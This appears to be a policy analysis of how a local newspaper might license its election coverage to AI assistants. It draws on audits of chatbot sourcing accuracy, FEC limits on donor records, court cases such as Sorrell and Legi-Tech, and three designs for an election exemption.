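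Democracy Works (2026) covers federal, state and local elections, down to school boards, in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people, so a small town in Alder County might be missing. The group offers AI developers source attribution and quotes prices on request. Its *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* recommends that developers who can't use its live data send voters to TurboVote instead.

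Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, has the clearest published contract terms. Customers may use its data in internal or external products, but its *Terms of Use* forbid them to share the full datasets and require them to prevent bulk downloads by others, which engineers can detect in logs. The terms don't restrict the purpose of use, so a consultancy could buy the data to plan a campaign, provided that it didn't pass the data on.

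The chatbots' rules distinguish between purposes more than the feeds do. OpenAI now forbids campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but lets campaigns use its tools for internal briefings, planning and translation. Anthropic tests Claude on 300 legitimate election requests, including requests to create campaign content. The consultancy could therefore use either chatbot to prepare for a campaign. Its mass messages would break OpenAI's rules, but Anthropic would probably consider them legitimate as long as they weren't deceptive.

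### Does licensed news improve the answers?

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the sources of news excerpts. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave the tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the source within its first three results. Together the tools got more than 60 percent of the answers wrong.

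Some of the publishers had licensing deals. The *San Francisco Chronicle* let OpenAI's search crawler in, and its owner, Hearst, was an OpenAI partner, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts. ChatGPT's search tool failed completely on 57 percent of all the excerpts. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) uses this figure to argue that licensing had only made inaccurate retrieval look legitimate.

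That conclusion is too strong because the test measured only whether a tool could find the source of a quotation, not whether its answers were true. Ten excerpts per publisher are also too few to compare licensed publishers with the rest. The result does show that signing a deal does not ensure that a chatbot will reliably find and credit the publisher's articles.

The BBC normally blocks AI companies' crawlers but opened its site to them for its first test, in December 2024. Journalists still found significant problems in 51 percent of the answers. ASIS International reports that the BBC's figure had fallen to 37 percent by the later EBU study. In the EBU study as a whole, 31 percent of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major inaccuracies, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*. Gemini did worst, with significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers. A publisher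 whose articles reach an assistant may still be credited with claims it never made.

Newsrooms that owned all the articles they needed were cautious too. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) describes how TV2, *Dagbladet* and *VG* planned chatbots to answer readers' questions about politics before Norway's 2025 parliamentary election, then shelved the plans. *VG*'s AI manager explained that the newspaper demanded greater accuracy because the country has many parties and readers ask more detailed questions about domestic politics. Readers who tried the chatbots also showed little interest.

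The most encouraging evidence comes from a chatbot with one carefully chosen source. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, reports an experiment around California's November 2024 referendums that randomly assigned voters to use either a chatbot given the state's official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot's users got better at answering in-depth questions about the ballot measures. This supports an assistant like the authority's, but the source was an official document and both groups had access to the same information, so the experiment tested the chatbot format, not the value of adding journalism.

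However, curated sources can't answer every question. An assistant limited to the *Courier* and the authority's website would have nothing on a candidate whom neither had covered, while one that searched the open web might find a page the candidate's opponents had written. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) calls this a "coverage-trust trade-off".

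### The missing comparison

Earlier evaluations of chatbots in elections have "never isolated model behavior from retrieval noise", according to *Polistemics* (2026), so a bad answer could come from the model or from its search results. A licence makes the cause even harder to isolate because it usually brings several things at once, such as access to paywalled articles, quick corrections and clean text.

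A useful experiment would ask three versions of one model the same questions on the same day. The blocked version's search tool couldn't read the *Courier*, the open version could read the paper's public pages, and the licensed version would also have its feed. Comparing the blocked and open versions would show how access to the public pages affects the answers, and the paper can grant that access by letting a crawler in. Comparing the open and licensed versions would show what the licence adds. Graders shouldn't know which version wrote an answer, and some questions should concern matters that only the local paper has reported.

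Suppose 14 percent of the open version's answers were wrong, about the rate in Innovating for the Public Good's October sample, and the feed cut this to 10 percent. Researchers would need about 1,000 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive. De la Fuente and colleagues had 150 ordinary English answers per model. With a sample of that size, researchers could reliably detect only a much larger drop, to about 5 percent.

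*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) offers a cheaper way to start. It uses five questions about the midterms, each with ten fixed search results drawn mainly from articles that real chatbots had cited. One article wrongly attributed views about the 9/11 attacks to the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed. Because the results don't change, differences in the answers must come from the models. A researcher could instead keep the model fixed, replace one weak result with a *Courier* article and see whether the answer improved. This would show how much a good article helps once the system has found it, but not how often a licence leads the system to find it.

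### Do blocked newspapers leave worse sources?

Robots.txt surveys show that reputable news sites disallow AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Audits of AI answers support a narrower worry than the one some people infer from these surveys, that chatbots must be filling up with misinformation.

In the midterm audits, chatbots cited newspapers often and partisan sites rarely. In Innovating for the Public Good's data, partisan outlets supplied only 8.3 percent of citations even on questions that repeated attacks on candidates. De la Fuente and colleagues found no model that tended to cite partisan sources, and no sign in the citations that anyone had successfully manipulated the training data.

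Other tests did find bad sources. A 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of websites in a third of the answers it tested. Innovating for the Public Good used questions that people commonly type into Google, whereas NewsGuard tested for one network's false claims. Few other sites may carry those claims, so a chatbot that searches for them is more likely to find the network's sites.

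Schaul and Duncan found something similar in local voter guides. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site had put the county in the wrong congressional district. The site's owner was surprised, called it "a small beta site" and corrected the page. Another site made largely with AI tools was among the sources that chatbots used most.

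Newspapers' refusals may have helped such sites, but the *Post*'s analysis doesn't show that they did. The Georgia error was about a district boundary, which official maps could have settled without journalism. Chatbots also choose their sources for reasons unrelated to blocking. Meta's Muse Spark model cited social media far more than the others, mostly Meta's Instagram and Facebook. Citations of social media fell sharply in October across the products that Innovating for the Public Good studied.

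Researchers could test whether blocking pushes chatbots toward worse sources by matching the organisation's citations with the robots.txt files of local newspapers. If it does, answers about races where the main local paper blocks search crawlers should cite more AI-made and partisan pages than answers about similar races where the paper allows them. Papers that block may differ in other ways, such as size, so following the same races before and after a paper changed its rules would give stronger evidence.

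The effect is most likely to appear in a place like Alder County, where one newspaper may be the only outlet that sends a reporter to council meetings.

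## Purpose limits on electoral records and the risks of an election exemption

An election exemption would open the *Courier*'s journalism to only one kind of AI use. American election law has similarly limited the use of campaign records since the 1970s. People may look up who gave money to a federal campaign, but they may not copy the donors' names to ask them for more money.

### Donor records and voter lists

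Political committees must report the name, address, occupation and employer of each person who gives them more than $200 in a year or an election cycle. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, publishes the reports within 48 hours. Under 52 U.S.C. 30111(a)(4), nobody may sell or use information copied from them "for the purpose of soliciting contributions or for commercial purposes". Senator Bellmon of Oklahoma proposed the limit in 1971 because he expected list brokers to pester donors until they stopped giving. The bill's sponsor accepted it without much hope. "I do not know how we are going to prevent it from being done," he told the Senate, in a debate that the Second Circuit's *Federal Election Commission v. Political Contributions Data, Inc* (1991) quotes at length. (The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court in New York.)

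The FEC has clarified the limit through advisory opinions, which it issues to people who ask before they act. Its *Sale or use of contributor information* (2018) summarises them. Academics may use the records for research, and a candidate may write to an opponent's donors to answer an alleged defamation. Newspapers may print the names as long as fundraising or commerce isn't the main purpose. A company may not use the records even to check names already on its commercial list. Consent from the committee that filed the report doesn't make a prohibited use legal, although the committee may sell its own list.

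Most states forbid commercial use of their voter lists, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Voter Roll Privacy* (2024), whose state-by-state table dates from January 2023. Nevada, New York and several others allow only election-related uses. The lists often show a voter's party and which elections they voted in, but never how they voted. Enforcement is weak after a sale because a state can hardly track how buyers use the data or what they combine it with, according to Ballotpedia's *Availability of state voter files*.

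The *Courier*'s consultancy would qualify for the records under nearly all of these rules. Tennessee gives its list to anyone who certifies a political purpose. The Kansas Statutes make commercial use a misdemeanour but don't count selling the list solely for campaign purposes as commercial. The legislators who wrote such rules need voter lists to win their own seats, and they separated politics from commerce. The *Courier* wants to separate information from persuasion within politics, so it can copy a method of enforcement from electoral records but not their definition of permitted use.

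### Planted names

A committee may add up to ten invented donors to each report. It gives each one a real address, such as an employee's, and sends the FEC a confidential list of the invented names. It also credits them with a share of the small gifts it received, so its totals stay correct. If a fundraising letter arrives for an invented donor, the committee knows somebody has copied its report.

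Suppose a committee has planted ten names in each of five reports, and a broker copies a random 5 percent of the combined list. The broker has a 95 percent chance of missing any one planted name, so the chance of missing all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. The broker therefore has about a 92 percent chance of copying at least one. With only ten planted names, that chance would fall to about 40 percent.

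The method worked in 2015 against SW Technologies, a company that rented mailing lists to campaigns, but only because the company made a mistake. From 2013 it matched its database of 190 million registered voters against donor reports from two Republican committees and marked the people who had given. It used the marks to help choose about 200,000 people for a list called Republican Elite Donors. Planted names could not expose the matching, because an invented donor isn't in a voter database and never produces a match.

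Raw donor files then went, apparently by accident, to the firm that marketed the list, and about 40,000 copied names ended up in it. In June 2015, letters from the National Rifle Association and Jeb Bush's presidential campaign reached planted names. The company deleted a recent update but kept renting out the list until August, when a letter from Ted Cruz's campaign reached another planted name. According to the FEC's *Second General Counsel's Report*, the matching came to light only afterwards, through the company's responses and the investigation. The FEC's *Conciliation Agreement* (2019) treats the copying and the matching as violations and sets a penalty of $25,000, less than the $33,611 the company had taken in rentals.

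Of the uses in these cases, matching is the closest to fine-tuning a model on an archive, because the company used what the records revealed without having to pass them on. The FEC does apply the limit to such derived uses, though it can only act on those it finds out about. It told another company, Tally Up, that it could not score voter lists with aggregated donor data, according to the FEC's summary.

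### Two readings of "commercial purposes"

Courts have disagreed about the purpose of a sale even when nobody disputed what the seller did. A company called Political Contributions Data sold reports on donations by executives of 700 large corporations and by larger donors in each congressional district. The reports left out addresses and telephone numbers, and every page carried a warning against fundraising. The FEC thought that selling such lists for profit was a commercial purpose, and a trial judge agreed. The Second Circuit reversed. It read the limit as a ban on uses that would expose donors to solicitation, and it compared the reports to a newspaper. Only two of more than 100 customers said they had bought the reports for fundraising, and neither went through with it, in one case partly because the addresses were missing. The FEC later paid $54,610 for the company's lawyers.

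Legi-Tech, owned by the newspaper group McClatchy, sold online access to the same kind of records from 1985 to 1988, at first with addresses and telephone numbers. Customers saw the legal warning when they logged on, and Legi-Tech knew that some ignored it. Its staff wrote in their notes that the Teamsters union used the service to look for people who might give more. Another customer turned the data into a mailing list that included planted names. In its marketing plan, Legi-Tech counted on a government lawsuit for publicity.

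In *Federal Election Commission v. Legi-Tech, Inc.* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the company's argument that it was part of the press. The judge held that selling the lists was itself the forbidden commercial purpose, and thought the Second Circuit had interpreted the statute as if those words were not in it. She imposed a penalty of $20,000, about 7 percent of the $273,869 Legi-Tech had received from 42 customers. The Republicans had complained in October 1985, more than eleven years earlier, which is too long a wait for a newspaper that wants a purpose limit to work before polling day.

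Legi-Tech's warnings did little to stop customers who had a reason to ignore them. Political Contributions Data protected donors better by leaving out their addresses, which didn't require anyone to judge a customer's purpose. A newspaper can similarly supply the facts voters need and withhold its archive.

### Sorrell and the limits of a law about purpose

Legi-Tech also argued that the limit on using donors' names violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already upheld the limit in 1992 in a case against one of Legi-Tech's customers. It reasoned that the government had forced committees to disclose the names for one purpose, and that users had no right to the names except on the conditions attached to their disclosure. Newspapers publish their articles voluntarily, so a law limiting the use of those articles could not easily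 rest on the same reasoning.

A 2007 Vermont law is a closer comparison. It barred pharmacies from selling records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies from using those records in marketing, unless the doctor agreed. Researchers, insurers and journalists could still use the records. Sales representatives had used them to decide which doctors to visit and how to pitch to each one, much as the consultancy would use the *Courier*'s archive to write to voters.

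In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law. The law singled out marketing, which is speech with a particular content, and drug companies, which are particular speakers. The state's privacy argument failed because almost anyone else could get the records. The Court also held that Vermont could not withhold truthful information for fear that it would make sales pitches too persuasive.

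An election exemption that lets AI systems use news to inform voters but not to persuade them closely resembles the Vermont law, with campaigning in place of marketing. American courts protect campaign speech more strongly than advertising, so such a ban would probably fare worse than Vermont's. The Court did say that a law allowing disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances would be a different case. It also distinguished choices made by private people from those the state makes for them. The *Courier*'s own refusal to license the consultancy is therefore safe, but a statute that let publishers refuse only campaigns might not be.

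A law that merely grants permission for good purposes can have the same problem. In 1984 the Court struck down a rule that allowed pictures of banknotes only for purposes such as news and education, because officials would have to judge a picture's message to decide whether it qualified. Defenders of an exemption could answer that fair use already favours news reporting, teaching and research, and that the Court has been reluctant to apply ordinary free-speech tests to copyright.

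### Why planted names don't work for articles

Unlike an invented donor, which misleads only people who are misusing the records, an invented polling place could keep a resident from voting. Some reference publishers do plant harmless falsehoods. Rural, the telephone company in the *Feist* case of 1991, had put four fictitious listings in its directory. Feist copied them, which helped Rural prove the copying, but Rural still lost its copyright claim.

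A trivial true detail would be safer. If the *Courier* mentioned that the caretaker at one polling place keeps a three-legged cat, an AI answer that included the cat would almost certainly come from the paper. But the paper would see that answer only if it asked the right question itself, whereas a letter to an invented donor arrives at the committee's own address. The answer may also leave out the cat and cite no source. The consultancy's messages would go to voters it had selected, so the paper would learn of one only if a reader passed it on.

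The letter is itself the forbidden solicitation, so it proves the purpose as well as the copying. The cat would show only that some system had used the article, not why.

Marking the text can at least show who leaked it. Suppose the *Courier* writes ten sentences of its archive in two equally good versions and gives each licensee a different combination. That allows 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, more than enough for a county newspaper. If the consultancy then had a word-for-word copy, the paper could tell whether it came from the university or the authority, but a paraphrase would remove the mark.

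### Three designs

Publishers or legislators could write an election exemption in at least three ways.

- **Voluntary free licence.** The *Courier* publishes terms that let anyone retrieve its election coverage to answer voters' questions, and it reserves all other AI uses.
- **Statutory exemption.** A law gives that permission on behalf of every newspaper. If the law also sets a fee, it is a compulsory licence.
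- **Fact feed.** The *Courier* supplies short, checked entries instead of articles. They cover dates, polling places, voting rules, candidates and results, and they correct local rumours. Each has a source, a time and a link.

The statutory design resembles an older exception in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The Convention lets countries allow newspapers and broadcasters to reproduce articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the publisher has expressly reserved the right. That exception serves the press rather than software companies, and a publisher can opt out by printing one line. An election exemption with an equally easy opt-out would be much like the voluntary licence, except that newspapers would be included by default.

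### Who decides what is civic

New Mexico allows people to use its voter data only for governmental, election and campaign purposes. The Voter Reference Foundation, a group that publishes voter rolls, paid an intermediary $15,000 for the state's list in 2021. The foundation put the list on a free website and drew attention to a gap in the state's records of the 2020 vote. The Secretary of State's office, which oversees elections, called this misinformation and said it was not an election-related purpose. It referred the foundation for criminal investigation and stopped fulfilling its requests.

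A trial judge found that New Mexico had discriminated against the Voter Reference Foundation because of its viewpoint. On appeal, in *Voter Reference Foundation, LLC v. Torrez* (2025), the Tenth Circuit held that federal law, which requires states to open their voter-list records to public inspection, overrides New Mexico's limits on use. The federal appeals court in Boston had ruled similarly about Maine in 2024. The Tenth Circuit did not decide the free-speech question.

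The office that decided whether the group's purpose was legitimate was also the office the group was criticising, whatever the merits of its claims. A statutory exemption for news could easily recreate this conflict of interest, because someone would have to decide which AI services inform voters, and election officials are the obvious candidates. Under a voluntary licence, the newspaper decides. It may be no more impartial, but a user it turns away can try another newspaper. The feed largely avoids the need to decide who qualifies, because the newspaper chooses what to include and anyone can use it.

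Supporters of a statute can reply that laws often define difficult words, and that the FEC's advisory opinions show one way to do it: a company that isn't sure can ask first, and everybody can read the answer. The *Courier* could do the same at almost no cost by publishing its reply to each request. After reading twenty replies, a volunteer would probably understand the licence better than from any definition of "civic".

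### Parties, outlets and the state

A ban on campaign use may favour incumbents. Protect Democracy's *Why is voter registration data public?* argues that limiting access to voter lists would greatly help incumbents, because candidates use public lists to reach potential constituents. Restricting newspaper archives would probably have a similar effect. A councillor who has served eight years already knows every vote on the bus service, while a challenger has to look them up. If they excluded campaigns, both the voluntary licence and the statute would deny the challenger an AI tool for doing so. The challenger could still read the archive like anyone else, as the newspaper might point out, but that would be slower.

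The voluntary licence also affects which outlets an assistant relies on. If the authority's assistant used every outlet that signed up, partisan sites, which gain from every copy, could end up with an official audience. A statutory exemption avoids that selection by covering every newspaper, willing or not, but legislators would have to define which websites count as newspapers. For a feed, the authority could require two independent sources for each disputed entry, although Alder County may not have two.

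Any state that defines news outlets and fixes their fees gains some power over them. In 1934 Louisiana taxed the advertising income of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Nearly all of those papers opposed Senator Huey Long, though the law didn't mention politics. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in 1936. A board that set fees for AI use could favour friendly papers less visibly, for example by paying more for some kinds of coverage. A flat rate, paid through a collecting society that publishers control, would remove much of that discretion.

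A voluntary licence can also let the authority influence which news the assistant uses. Suppose the *Courier* reports that the authority moved a polling place without giving proper notice. The authority runs the assistant, so it could stop the assistant from retrieving that article. The licence should require the authority to take all of the paper's election coverage or none, and to give the paper a log of which articles the assistant used.

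### Reuse, and mistakes under the paper's name

SW Technologies lost control of the donor files even though its president had about 30 years' experience of the business and its rules. An AI company that retrieves articles also has copies, logs and backups that can end up in the wrong place, including a later training set. A voluntary licence can require the company to delete articles after, say, 30 days and to open its records to an auditor. A statutory exemption would also cover users who had signed no licence, and the newspaper might not know who they were. In Singapore, anyone with lawful access to a work may analyse it for commercial purposes, so a right to retrieve paywalled coverage could amount to a right to train on it. If a feed of facts leaks, the newspaper loses control of material that it could hardly have protected anyway.

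Chatbots sometimes credit publishers with claims the publishers never made, so a licence that requires credit would put the paper's name on some of the chatbots' mistakes. If the authority's assistant cited the *Courier* in 20,000 answers and misstated the article in 2 percent of them, 400 answers would attribute an error to the paper. Without the credit, though, residents couldn't check the answers. The licence could require the assistant to use exact quotations whenever it names the paper, but a general chatbot will not do that reliably.

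The feed handles this best because ordinary software can display an entry word for word beside the model's answer, show when the paper last checked it, and remove it when it expires. But if the *Courier* enters the wrong closing time, every assistant will repeat it. A statutory exemption is the weakest design here unless the law also gives newspapers a right to have errors corrected.

### Claims against other AI uses

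A publisher that gives its election coverage away might weaken its position in a fair use dispute. An AI company could cite the free licence as evidence that the *Courier* had no fees to lose. The paper has a good answer in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the model-train case, where the court accepted that people who give work away on conditions can have an economic interest in those conditions. Written terms that allow one use for free and charge for the others are better evidence of a market than no terms at all.

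The danger from a statute is more political, because once legislators have decided that voters' needs outweigh a publisher's refusal, they will hear the same argument about public health and natural disasters. The way courts read exceptions gives publishers some protection, since an express permission for elections suggests that lawmakers meant other uses to remain under the owner's control. Copyright treaties also restrict exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with the normal sale of a work. Election coverage is a large part of what a local paper sells in the weeks before a vote, so a broad exemption without payment could be hard to defend under that test.

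Much of what an exemption would allow, such as stating when the polls close, already needs no permission. An exemption adds more when a system has to copy an article to find the answer, such as the leaking roof that made the council move a polling place, or what candidates have said and done. But this is also the coverage a campaign would most want. An exemption limited to dates and places is safe but adds little, and extending it to interviews and council reports would help voters much more but also give the consultancy more material to use.

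### Hot news and the vote count

The facts in breaking news may be legally protected for a few hours. During the First World War, the International News Service copied Associated Press reports from bulletin boards and early editions on the East Coast and sent them to its own newspapers, which sometimes printed them before the AP's members could. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that this was unfair competition, although no one owned the news itself. The judge in the Legi-Tech case quoted that decision when she defended the value of donor lists.

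The "hot news" doctrine now survives only in some states' law and covers very little. In 1997 the Second Circuit ruled on a basketball league's claim against Motorola, whose pager displayed scores during games. The court limited hot-news claims to cases where someone has spent money gathering information, the information is valuable only while fresh, and a direct competitor free-rides on the work to an extent that threatens the original service. The league lost because Motorola had paid its own people to collect the scores. In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed misappropriation claims by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, ruling that federal copyright law displaced them.

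An election-night vote count fits a claim of hot-news misappropriation better than most news does. The AP gathers the count at considerable expense and sells it to broadcasters and AI companies, and the count loses most of its exclusive value once officials publish their own totals. A chatbot company that copied the count from a broadcaster's website would be free-riding on the AP and competing with companies that pay for the data. A company that collected the figures from county websites would be gathering the facts itself, as Motorola did.

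An exemption for "election information" that included live results could therefore destroy the sales that pay for the count. This is a serious defect in a broad statute, but the law could easily fix it by excluding results until officials have published them. The *Courier* might want the same exclusion in its voluntary licence. The AP's count for OpenAI includes local races only in major cities, so on county election night the paper's reporter may be the only one reporting council results as they come in.

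### The four requests under each design

| Request | The *Courier*'s wish | Voluntary free licence | Statutory exemption | Fact feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election authority's assistant | Accept | Allowed | Allowed without asking | Allowed, but without the articles |
| University study | Accept | Needs an added research clause | Not covered, though research exceptions may apply | No use, since the study needs the archive |
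| Commercial chatbot | Refuse | Allowed, unless the terms say "non-commercial" | Allowed, perhaps for a fee | Allowed, at little cost to the paper |
| Consultancy's persuasion model | Refuse | Refused, but hard to detect | Refused, but open to a free-speech challenge in the US | Gets the facts but not the archive |

The statutory exemption suits the *Courier* worst. It takes away the paper's power to refuse the chatbot and gives the authority nothing the paper wouldn't have granted. It would do more good in a county whose only newspaper refused everybody, or where volunteers couldn't get an answer from the publisher. A legislature that wants to help those places could limit the exemption to non-commercial services and let any newspaper opt out.

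The voluntary licence works well if it says "non-commercial" and includes research, but it then depends on users' honesty and excludes a commercial chatbot that many residents already use. With the feed, the *Courier* can keep refusing the chatbot everything except facts that the company could lawfully repeat anyway. The consultancy can use those facts too, so its message that a polling place has moved will at least give the right address. The paper can then offer its interviews and council reports to the authority, and its archive to the university, under separate signed licences.

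A feed takes work to maintain, though. If a burst pipe closes a polling place at noon on election day, somebody has to change the entry, and a newspaper with two reporters may have neither of them free. The authority will know about the closure first, so it would make sense for the authority to maintain the dates and places and for the *Courier* to supply only what officials can't or won't, such as the reason for a move or the correction of a rumour about it.
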